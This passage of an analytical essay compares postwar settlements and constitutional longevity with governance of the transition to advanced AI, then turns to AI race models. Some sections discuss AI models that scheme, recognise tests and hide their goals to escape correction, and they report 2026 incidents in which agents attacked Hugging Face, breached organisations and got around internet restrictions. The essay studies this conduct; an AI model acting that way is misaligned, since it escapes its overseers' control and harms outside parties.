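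Ikenberry and Sargent disagree less than it seems. Ikenberry counts everything from 1944 to 1951 as part of the settlement, so for him the change of plan happened during it. Sargent is more convincing about design, because nobody in 1944 was planning a Western alliance against one of the Big Four. But an order can be hard to leave even if nobody planned it, as with the QWERTY keyboard. The alliances improvised over a few years in the late 1940s outlasted the Soviet Union, which they were formed to oppose.

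Sargent believes this order has now ended, citing the American defence secretary's statement in February 2025 that his country was no longer "the primary guarantor of security in Europe". Ikenberry had already written about Donald Trump's first-term attack on the postwar order in *Reflections on After Victory* (2019). Recent events fit Ikenberry's theory poorly. In the example with points, the victor has the most to gain from the rules once its lead has shrunk. America's share of world output fell from about half in 1950 to a quarter in 1980, yet American support for the rules has since weakened. Sargent argues that this is because only some Americans gained. New York's financiers did well out of globalisation, while factory towns in Ohio and Michigan lost jobs to East Asia, so a bargain that benefited the country as a whole could still lose voters' support.

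### One opportunity that closed and one that nobody used

The first atomic test took place on 16 July 1945, twenty days after the signing of the UN Charter, so the new system for keeping the peace had no provision for atomic weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on a new UN commission, proposed an international authority to control atomic energy everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, and no country could veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union objected to losing its veto and to letting the Americans keep their bombs in the meantime. The Baruch Plan had failed by the end of the year, partly because of the veto, a rule that had helped to get the great powers into the UN.

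The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, and Chesterman writes that by 1953 the moment for international control had passed. That year Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and knowledge with countries that promised not to seek weapons, which was almost the reverse of Baruch's idea. International control may never have been possible, since Stalin might have refused any plan that let inspectors into the Soviet Union.

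The end of the Cold War was also an upheaval, and it left the United States with a larger lead than any country had held for centuries. But it produced no new settlement like those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. Germany reunited inside NATO, and the IMF and the UN carried on. Ikenberry takes this as evidence for his theory, arguing that Soviet leaders gave way with little resistance partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit their weakness. Sargent sees the same continuity as a failure to rethink. American leaders could no longer say whether Russia was an enemy or a future member of their order, and NATO, an alliance for defending Western Europe, ended up fighting in Afghanistan.

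Both could be right. After 1945, countries had to build new institutions because the old ones had collapsed, whereas in 1991 the winning side's institutions were intact and easier to keep using than to replace. With so few cases this is only a guess, but a shock may open an order to change mainly when it also destroys the arrangements people would otherwise have kept.

### How long do constitutions last?

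Major postwar settlements are few, but the hundreds of national constitutions give a rough idea of how long founding documents usually survive. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identified 792 that independent countries adopted between 1789 and 2006. Countries had replaced 518 of these and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. About 7% did not last two years, half were gone by 18, and only 19% reached 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), put life expectancy at 19 years.

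If half of all constitutions end within 18 years and the risk never changes, about 32% of those in force end each decade, three times the rate at which the imaginary society in the first section switched between good and bad government. Only 15% would then last 50 years, but 19% actually do, which suggests that older constitutions are somewhat safer. On these odds, a constitution has perhaps a 5% chance, or slightly more, of lasting as long as the UN Charter has.

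Unlike a national constitution, however, the Charter does not face the main danger that Elkins and colleagues describe, because the UN has no ruler with an army who could replace it. In their theory, a constitution usually falls when a ruler wants more power than it allows, often during a war or another crisis. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from winning re-election in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one.

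A constitution that is easy to amend is more likely to survive, because people who want something different can change it instead of replacing it. Ginsburg and Melton credit this flexibility for the 200-year life of Norway's constitution. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports their finding that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever adopted had lasted 100 years. That makes long survival look rarer than it is, because most of the 900 were adopted too recently to have reached that age. The UN Charter has lasted despite being very hard to amend, perhaps because its members reinterpret it instead. Elkins and colleagues expect reinterpretation by courts to have the same effect within countries.

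Countries can replace their constitutions often without changing much about how they are governed. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions after 1844, mostly under authoritarian rule. Chile kept Pinochet's 1980 constitution, with many amendments, after it returned to democracy. A count of replacements therefore exaggerates how quickly the political system changed in the Dominican Republic and misses a major change in Chile.

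Terms that a victor imposes seem not to last as long as others. In *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (2008), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that constitutions written during a foreign occupation, or within two years of its end, last 13 years on average, or only five not counting the years of occupation. This fits Ikenberry's view that a victor should seek agreement, although occupied countries are often unstable for other reasons too.

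Japan is the main exception. In February 1946 General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American occupation, gave his staff a week to draft a constitution, and 62 years later nobody had formally amended it. But for 81% of topics, the new text and the Japanese constitution of 1889 either both covered the topic or both left it out. This measure ignores the content of the provisions, so it doesn't capture the change from an emperor who ruled to one who doesn't. Elkins and colleagues suspect that American military protection helped to preserve the document.

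### What lasted and what changed

| Arrangement | Origin | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Veto for the great powers | American draft of 1943 | Still in force |
| France's permanent seat | Churchill's wish for a European counterweight | Still in force |
| Troops for the Security Council | UN Charter, 1945 | Never existed |
| Fixed exchange rates | Bretton Woods, 1944 | Ended in the 1970s |
| IMF | Bretton Woods, 1944 | Still exists, with a different purpose |
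| International control of atomic energy | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Never existed |
| NATO | Early Cold War, 1949 | Still exists, with a weaker American commitment |

Membership, vetoes and alliances have lasted much better than purposes and economic rules. One reason may be that changing a seat or a veto requires the consent of whoever holds it. Fixed exchange rates depended on the United States selling gold at a set price, and it could stop when that became too expensive. If this is right, a rule is safest when its beneficiaries can block any change, and weakest when it needs a powerful country to keep doing something burdensome. The UN's planned army is an extreme case of the second kind, because governments never supplied the troops.

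A settlement's provisions can also survive on paper with little practical effect. The UN was meant to have a central role in economic and social matters, and its Charter still has a chapter on them, but van der Merwe and Hadshar point out that the Bretton Woods institutions took over much of the economic part.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Van der Merwe and Hadshar studied the Charter because many people expect the transition to advanced AI to lead to an international agreement. The timing is probably the most useful part of their account for anyone planning one. By the time Germany surrendered, the Americans had been revising their draft for over two years, and countries without a draft of their own mostly argued about details.

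Chesterman focuses more on how AI differs from nuclear technology. Nuclear energy depends on well-defined techniques and on materials that only some countries have, and bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide. AI has a huge range of uses, and he expects AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide. Private companies also do most of the leading work on AI, whereas the UN's members are governments. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024, but it is not binding and only encourages companies to obey the law.

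Chesterman also thinks the politics are worse. When Eisenhower spoke to the UN in 1953, the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still visible. In January 2026, Chesterman saw no harm from AI that people could picture as vividly, and no appetite for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He fears that institutions that might have prevented a first AI emergency will come too late to prevent even the second.

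The history of the bomb suggests that an emergency might not be enough either. In 1946 atomic energy had nearly everything Chesterman finds missing in AI. The materials were scarce, governments controlled the research, and people had seen photographs of the bombed cities. The United States, the only country with the weapon, offered to give it up on conditions, but the negotiations failed within seven months.

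## Is the passage to advanced AI one decision or a long series of corrections?

In 1955, nine years after Bernard Baruch proposed international control of atomic energy, John von Neumann asked in *Can We Survive Technology?* how people could live without such control. He had worked on the first atomic bombs and was now a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He observed that faster machines had rarely led people to do the same things in less time, because human habits and reaction times set the pace. Instead, companies, armies and governments did bigger things over larger areas. This relieved the strains that new technology caused as long as there was new territory to expand into. By 1955 the effects of technology reached across the whole Earth, so there was nowhere left to expand.

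Von Neumann thought a ban on dangerous technologies would fail because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related. Even military secrecy, he thought, keeps secret science apart from open science for only about five years. A ban would also have to cover the whole world, and an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. He thought abolishing war would be better, but the revulsion against war that followed the First World War had not lasted twenty years. He concluded that people would have to make "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" from day to day or year to year.

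He added that new technology transforms politics in unpredictable ways and that most early guesses about it are wrong. His own guesses support this, since he thought energy might be free within a few decades and that people would probably be changing the climate deliberately on a huge scale.

Von Neumann's main reason for hope was that humanity had survived similar tests before. This is weak evidence, because if humanity had failed one, nobody would be around to report it. But he also feared that a minor invention in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure, and after an error like that there may be no further decisions to make. He also asked for *correct* decisions, which is a harder standard to meet than decisions that people can correct later.

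### Institutions that can change their minds

Caleb Watney, who runs public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, took the title of his 2026 essay, *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, from von Neumann's phrase. He worries that talk of a "singularity" makes people look for a single solution, such as a technical breakthrough, a landmark law or a treaty with China. As an example of how quickly expert advice can reverse, he notes that two or three years ago, AI safety researchers wanted developers to train models on research about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, so that the models would understand the goal. Now many of them want to keep that research out of the training data, because it can also teach models how to get around safeguards. A law requiring the earlier practice would now be doing harm.

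Watney therefore wants institutions that can detect their own mistakes. He suggests an investigator for AI accidents, like the American agency that investigates plane crashes, along with independent auditors and a properly funded federal centre for testing AI, which he says would cost about $84 million a year. He is encouraged that after 1955 governments agreed on test bans, a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a hotline between Washington and Moscow. Some corrections came late, as governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Others went too far and made nuclear power almost impossible to build for a generation.

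But Watney also says that on at least two occasions, avoiding nuclear war depended on the judgement of a single Soviet officer. Those officers could not have corrected a mistake, so the nuclear age included both one-time decisions and a long series of corrections. He also concedes that governments had about 25 years to build nuclear institutions and will probably have far less time for AI. They may have to fit a decade of trial and error into a few years.

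The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the transition to take much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and the slow process of people and organisations learning to use them. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

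Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will give a system serious responsibilities only after it has done well with minor ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole them, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. People would therefore have practised on smaller errors before the most serious ones became possible. As an example of regulation catching up, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. Afterwards, new rules limited trading when prices fell too fast.

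In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly recommend *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them, whatever causes them. For example, hospitals could strengthen their computer systems, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a system that relies on one barrier has no protection once that barrier fails. They regard a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals as a speculative risk, meaning that the true probability may be zero and research could show whether it is. Still, they advise governments to be ready to change course.

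The later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) acknowledges that governments have done little about resilience. Resilience requires legislatures to find money, agencies to cooperate, and warnings to reach thousands of hospitals, schools and power companies. The American government is not good at any of this. So the argument for correction depends on ordinary policymaking working better than it has, when it will have the most to do.

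*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. I think this is the right objection. We can learn something about how fast factories change from forty years of slow electrification, but not much about a technology that might eventually redesign factories itself.

### One attempt that has to work

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that the most important step can't be corrected. Yudkowsky wrote earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) divides the transition into two periods, Before and After. Before, AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After, a superintelligence would succeed at either if it tried. They argue that researchers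 have to find ways to control AI's goals Before, and that those methods have to work After, in conditions where nobody has been able to test them.

An online supplement to the book, which readers debated under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares testing an AI before it has power to testing a future dictator. Suppose you tested whether your co-worker Bob should rule your country by making him the pretend dictator of your town. If he behaved well, you would have learned little, because the townspeople could still throw him out. Once he commanded the army, he would have options he never had in the test.

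Researchers could try to read an AI's mind, or build a simulation so convincing that the AI thinks it has a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that these methods help only if researchers have a correct theory of how the AI's mind works and how it will change as the AI becomes more capable or designs its successors. That theory would itself be untested. They acknowledge that engineers sometimes succeed on the first attempt, as with some space probes, but say that those engineers understood what they were building and AI researchers do not.

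Even if AI improves gradually from Before to After, at some point people will no longer be able to learn from a failure. People often object that gradual improvement means there will be no sudden moment of danger, but the argument doesn't depend on one.

Some people who take the danger seriously don't accept the book's conclusion. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls an AI takeover plausible but rejects the argument that it is more than 98% likely. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI. The last question matters most here because what happens in that period determines how many chances people will get to learn.

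### Would dangerous systems give themselves away?

In the same debate, an alignment researcher replied that there will be many Bobs. Today's AI systems do short, well-defined tasks. Their successors will do the work of an intern, then of a senior employee, and later perhaps the equivalent of running a town and then a province. For disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He expects failures to grow as the systems do. If the world ends badly, he thinks, people will have "had many shots and missed them all".

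Other readers answered that a model might behave well just because it couldn't yet win. Researchers who catch a model scheming and train it to stop may have removed the bad goal, or only the signs of it. Test scores would improve either way, but the next generation of models would be safer if the goal was gone and harder to catch scheming if only the signs were.

How much we learn from the tests depends on how a dangerous model would behave in them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model would seize power if it could. If such a model gives itself away in one test out of five, it has about a 1% chance of passing 20 tests in a row, so a model that passes them all has only about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model can recognise every test, or never has a reason to misbehave in one, we learn nothing from its passing and the risk is still 10%. The researcher thinks reality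 is close to the first case, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think it will be close to the second by the time it matters.

There are reasons to expect some AIs to act too early. A weak AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try if it expected a more powerful one to replace it soon, and a failed attempt would give people a real warning. The researcher also doubts that a model would do nothing for several generations so that a later one could succeed. But a model that expected later ones to share its aims might be willing to wait.

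The researcher's strongest point is about a story in the book where an AI becomes dangerous after an unusually large computation that runs for 16 hours on 200,000 chips. He finds it hard to believe that an alignment method would work one day and fail completely the next. But methods can work at small scale and fail at large scale, and a gradual failure helps only if people see it and stop.

### How reliable does correction have to be?

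People can correct an error only if someone notices it, there is time to respond, someone has the authority to act, and the damage is reversible.

Suppose the transition consists of 20 decisions, each with an independent 10% chance of a grave error. If people correct nine out of ten errors, each decision has a 1% chance of leaving an uncorrected error. The chance that no uncorrected errors remain after all 20 decisions is 0.99 to the power 20, or about 82%.

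| Share of grave errors that people correct | Chance that no grave error stands |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Half | 36% |
| 9 in 10 | 82% |
| 19 in 20 | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 98% |

A single decision with the same 10% risk would have a 90% chance of going well, so 20 decisions are safer than one only if people correct about 95% of the errors. That is hard because all four conditions have to hold at once. If each holds nine times out of ten, independently of the others, people correct only 66% of errors, and the chance that no grave error goes uncorrected is about 50%. To correct 95% of errors, each condition would have to hold almost 99% of the time.

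This comparison is a little unfair to correction, since a single decision that settled everything would probably be riskier than any of the small ones. If the single decision had a 50% chance of going wrong, the series would be safer as long as people corrected about two-thirds of the errors. Taking small steps can also reduce the risk of each one, as Popper thought when he argued for piecemeal reform. If each of the 20 decisions had a risk of 0.5% instead of 10%, the chance of no grave error would be 90% even if nobody corrected anything. So supporters of correction can make their case by showing either that people fix nearly all mistakes or that small decisions rarely go badly wrong.

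The errors may also affect one another. Watney compares AI policy to a machine in which one faulty part can ruin the rest. A scandal over the government's use of AI, for instance, could make it politically impossible for years to hire the experts who would catch other errors.

The example can also include Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Suppose the twentieth decision is to build an AI that could resist correction, and that it has a 50% chance of going wrong. If people correct nine in ten errors in the other 19 decisions, the chance that no grave error remains is 41%. Correcting every error in those 19 would raise it only to 50%. Someone who believed these numbers would put most of their effort into making the last decision less risky or making sure it is never taken.

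The two positions are compatible. Watney says some moments may need decisive action, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't deny that people will learn from smaller mistakes along the way. They disagree about how much those lessons reduce the risk of the last step. Nobody knows whether the 50% figure should be 5% or 95%, and that number matters more than how well people handle the other 19 decisions.

### Which errors should people correct first?

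MacAskill's objection to protopianism, the approach of solving problems one by one, also applies to a series of corrections. He argues that the approach gives people no way to rank problems when many arrive together, and in Forethought's essay on viatopia he warns that it may encourage them to take short-term gains at the expense of the long term. A disease that AI could cure next year is more urgent than a flaw in a treaty about distant asteroids, but the flaw may be much harder to fix later.

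Suppose that four of the 20 decisions could do permanent damage, and that officials have time to review only ten. They correct nine in ten of the errors in the decisions they review and none of the errors in the rest. If they review only two of the four dangerous decisions, the chance of avoiding permanent damage is 79%. If they review all four, it is 96%. Officials review ten decisions in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which ones they choose.

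Watney would probably want to protect the ability to change course, because he wants mistakes to be "fixable, not permanent". Officials could then rank problems without a picture of the ideal society, by starting with whatever they would be least able to undo. But this doesn't settle whether to speed up medicine or slow down for safety, since the deaths of people waiting for a cure are permanent too. It also doesn't help when nobody can tell which decisions are permanent. In 1945 few people would have guessed that France's seat on the Security Council would last longer than the system of fixed exchange rates.

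### The incidents of 2026

Events this year have tested all four conditions on a small scale. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) describes another incident at OpenAI.

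| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Began containing the agents on 20 July; announced a two-week pause in some training on 18 August |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks, as it wrote on 31 August |
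| An OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions | 20 September | By 25 September | Stopped that training run, then paused other work on its most capable models |

People were slow to notice the errors, and those who noticed were not always the ones responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic announced its breaches ten days after OpenAI's discovery, and about three months after the earliest of them happened. OpenAI's accident may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records, as supporters of correction would hope, but the dates alone don't establish that.

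There was enough time because AI doesn't yet improve very fast from one week to the next, so a delay of a week or even three months did not put the companies hopelessly behind. In an intelligence explosion like the one Tillman imagines, the systems that caused the accident would be obsolete long before anyone discussed it.

The companies had the authority to stop their own work, and they used it. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some training too, although in February it had weakened its commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer stop development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Both companies could have carried on, and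 their restraint was better than many sceptics would have predicted.

Nobody else had clear authority to make them stop, or to stop their rivals. Anthropic released a new model on 22 September, in the week that OpenAI paused, and Google announced one on 30 September. The safety accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026) that on 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". It is too early to say whether he will be able to order a company to halt a training run. So far the condition has held only because those who made the errors agreed to correct them. Altman and others have called for a slower pace across the industry, but companies don't have to comply.

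The damage from these incidents seems to have been limited, though a breach is never completely reversible, since nobody can make an intruder forget what it has read. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the easiest correction of the year, because a model that was never released doesn't have to be recalled. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), Reuters described how the company dropped plans for an October release because the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority. If a company had instead published the model's weights for anyone to download, it could not have taken them back.

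The record on repeated errors is worse. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after strengthening its controls, and the next incident came 23 days later. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026), linked the latest pause to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed American government websites. So the July attack was not an isolated accident that one fix could keep from recurring. OpenAI says it will resume training only when it is confident it has more safeguards in place.

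These events also count against an assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, that the risks of AI will come mainly from its use in the world rather than its development. This assumption is why Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives people time. But the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's breaches happened during tests, and the September incident happened during training, so these systems reached other people's computers without anyone having to adopt them. Testing a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones is less reassuring if the test can do damage outside the laboratory.

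The alignment researcher's forecast has done better. He expected failures to appear before AI was able to do its worst, and they have. But Yudkowsky and Soares would rightly reply that all of this happened Before. In each case, the company could stop its systems once it decided to. That shows that people can correct AI that doesn't or can't resist them, and that companies will accept a few weeks' delay to do so. It is little evidence that people could correct AI that would hide its errors from the people checking, act during the week before they found out, or persuade whoever had the authority that nothing was wrong.

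A longer record of successful corrections would give only limited reassurance. Suppose that companies build 20 more generations of AI, each more powerful than the last, and correct every serious error in time. If each generation had a 14% chance of an error that nobody could correct, a clean record would still occur about one time in twenty. The record would therefore be consistent with a substantial risk in generation 21, even if that generation were like the others. If it is the first that could successfully resist its makers, the previous 20 are not a fair sample. To be confident about generation 21, people would need to understand why the earlier corrections worked.

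## Can a shared picture of abundance change the path?

The AI companies that paused work in 2026 did so while their rivals carried on. A company or country would find it easier to slow down if it expected to do well even when somebody else got there first. Describing a good end state could therefore affect which route rivals take, because they have less reason to take risks now if they believe there will be plenty for all of them. This is the best reply to the complaint that such descriptions ignore the transition.

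Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his 1986 book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, has made this argument for years. Economists call one outcome *Pareto-preferred* to another if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Drexler uses *Paretotopia* for futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present, including the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor. In his London talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) imagined a future in which billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the global poor are still at the bottom but have orbital spacecraft.

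### Sharing against racing

Suppose two powers each hold 1 unit of resources, and AI will raise the total to 2,000. Each tenfold gain in resources raises a power's satisfaction by 1, from 0 at 1 unit to 1 at 10 units and 2 at 100. An equal split gives each power 1,000 units and a satisfaction of 3.0. If they race, the loser keeps its 1 unit and the winner takes the rest, for a satisfaction of 3.3. With even odds, racing gives an average satisfaction of 1.65. Racing beats the equal split only for a power with more than a 91% chance of winning.

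Growth gives each side much more to lose by fighting, though it does not make a greedy share less attractive in itself. Taking 90% instead of 50% adds 0.26 to a power's satisfaction whatever the total is. If AI raised the total only from 2 to 3, an equal split would give each power a satisfaction of just 0.18, and a power that took 90% would leave the other with less than a third of what it had before. With a total of 2,000, an equal split would give each power 3.0, and even a power that got only 10% would be 200 times richer than it is now.

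This depends on the powers seeing the whole expansion in advance and making one decision about it. Drexler (2024) admits in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an article that reworks the talk, that a series of small decisions would be different. If the total only doubled, to 4, racing would be worthwhile for anyone with more than a 63% chance of winning. If it kept doubling and the powers made a new decision each time, they would face that lower threshold at every step, although they might end up just as rich.

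No government can be sure it would win. Drexler (2025), in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, points out that Chinese hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered them in 2023. He adds that confidence would be dangerous too, because a country that expected to lose might attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. But governments act on what they believe, and an American official who looked at his country's ninefold lead in computing power might well put its chance of winning above 91%. A stronger argument for persuading him to share is that the race itself could go wrong. If it had a 10% chance of ending in an AI disaster that left him no better off than today, racing would be worth only 0.9 × 3.3 = 2.97 even if his country were otherwise certain to win, slightly less than sharing.

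### Rank, ideology and fear

The argument assumes that each extra unit of resources adds less satisfaction than the one before. If satisfaction instead rises in proportion to resources, an equal split gives each power 1,000, and a race with even odds also gives each 1,000 on average. A power with better than even odds would then do better on average by racing. Few people want a thousand houses, but a government that wants its ideology to govern as many people as possible may care about the last million people as much as the first. Some utilitarians may likewise value the last galaxy as much as the first, though moral trade might satisfy them if others wanted less.

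Rivals may also care about being ahead. If winning the race adds 1 to a power's satisfaction and losing subtracts 1, rank matters as much as a tenfold change in resources, and the threshold for racing falls from 91% to about 75%. If rank matters three times as much, the threshold falls to 65%. Drexler thinks great wealth would make differences in status easier to bear, but he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". In a later essay he concedes that his numbers may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

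Fear is harder to deal with, because two powers with 1,000 units each could both build far larger armies than they have now. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that abundance gives rivals a reason to cooperate but doesn't make them safe. For safety, he relies on AI to design and mass-produce defensive weapons until attacking is pointless, and on *structured transparency*, inspections that reveal particular facts, such as whether missiles are ready to launch, without exposing other secrets. He writes that "advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything", but this leaves open how rivals would position them without alarming each other, as a missile shield might.

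Even rivals who care only about resources face a dilemma. If one power shares, the other gets 3.3 by racing and 3.0 by sharing. If one races, the other gets 1.65 by racing and 0 by sharing. Each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that it underrates the risks of racing and the chance that one country's race will provoke another's. If any race carries a 10% risk of disaster, a lone racer gets only 2.97, so a power does best to share if it expects the other to share, and to race if it expects the other to race. For both to share, each has to believe in abundance and believe that its rival does too.

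In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler (2025) values mutual cooperation at 95 for each side, domination at 100 for the winner, and defeat at −100. On these figures, racing is better than cooperating only if the chance of winning is above 97.5%. But domination is still worth more than cooperation, so a power that was sure its rival would cooperate could gain by cheating. Drexler thinks governments mostly fail to consider cooperation because they assume that reliable defence is technically impossible. He proposes that the side that first sees the opportunity press the other with what the economist Thomas Schelling called warnings, which describe what will happen anyway, instead of threats to punish. A warning that an arms race could destroy both countries is believable because nobody has to carry it out.

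Drexler doesn't expect leaders to accept any of this yet. He wants analysts and unofficial diplomats to draft agreements now, starting from technologies that already sound plausible, such as very cheap solar power. The drafts would then be ready when reality gives governments a "hard shove", as the American draft of the UN Charter was in 1945. But the Charter's planners worked in a government office with a war already under way, while Drexler's analysts would have to persuade several governments that such abundance was coming at all. His record may not help them. In the comments on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, one reader calls his long-term predictions extremely poor, and another recommends him on what is technically possible but not on when it will happen. Both criticisms matter for the argument about racing, because leaders have little reason to share if the abundance arrives after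 they leave office.

### How enmity becomes danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how teams in a race trade safety for speed. Each of *n* teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of ability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

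Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is the extra danger in the one case out of *n* where it would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With *µ* at 1 and two teams that hate each other (*e* = 1), safety is a half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to a half, the chance of disaster falls to zero. With five teams, the same fall in enmity reduces the danger only from 80% to 60%.

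More knowledge increases the danger in this case. If both hostile teams know exactly how capable each team is, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead.

A promise to share would affect *e*. Suppose the two powers from the earlier example are the two teams, and a disaster would leave them where they are now, with a satisfaction of 0. Enmity is then the fraction of the winner's satisfaction that the loser misses out on.

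| What the loser gets | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | Chance of disaster if everybody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its original 1 unit | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 1% of the total (20 units) | 0.61 | 17% | 48% |
| 10% (200 units) | 0.29 | 0% | 26% |
| Half (1,000 units) | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Even a small share helps a lot, which strengthens Drexler's case, since a winner might agree to give up 10% far more readily than half. The effect is smaller if cutting corners matters much more than ability. With *µ* at 0.2, a promise of 10% reduces the danger only from 90% to 66% when nobody knows any team's ability. The figures also depend on how bad a disaster would be. Two governments that thought it would kill everybody would already have low enmity, because losing would be so much better than disaster. A loser also has to believe that the winner will keep the promise, a problem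 that enforceable agreements would have to solve.

Drexler's inspections could make a close race more dangerous if they told both sides who was ahead. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden abilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Inspectors might avoid the worst of both problems by checking that each side follows the safety rules without revealing how well its systems perform, though it may be hard to examine a system's safety without learning what it can do.

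Other models suggest that a vision would have to convince nearly everyone. In Polborn (2025), all players settle on the same level of risk even when they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels can last, so convincing four governments out of five might change nothing. Polborn also finds that more players reduce recklessness, while Armstrong and his co-authors mostly find that more players increase the danger, so the models differ on whether a race with fewer teams would be safer.

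Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of losing matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People's attitudes to risk did not fully explain who chose it. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind also played a part. This fits the enmity model, but the experiment varied only the risk, not the competition, so it didn't test whether sharing the prize would make people more careful.

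### Two offers of plenty

The Marshall Plan is a famous case of a country using abundance to change how others behaved. In 1947 the American secretary of state, George Marshall, invited European countries to plan a joint recovery with American aid. Sixteen countries took part, and the United States provided about $13 billion over four years. France, which had wanted to keep German industry weak, came to accept a German recovery as part of a wider European one. The participants had to agree on how to divide the aid, and the organisation they set up for this later became the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

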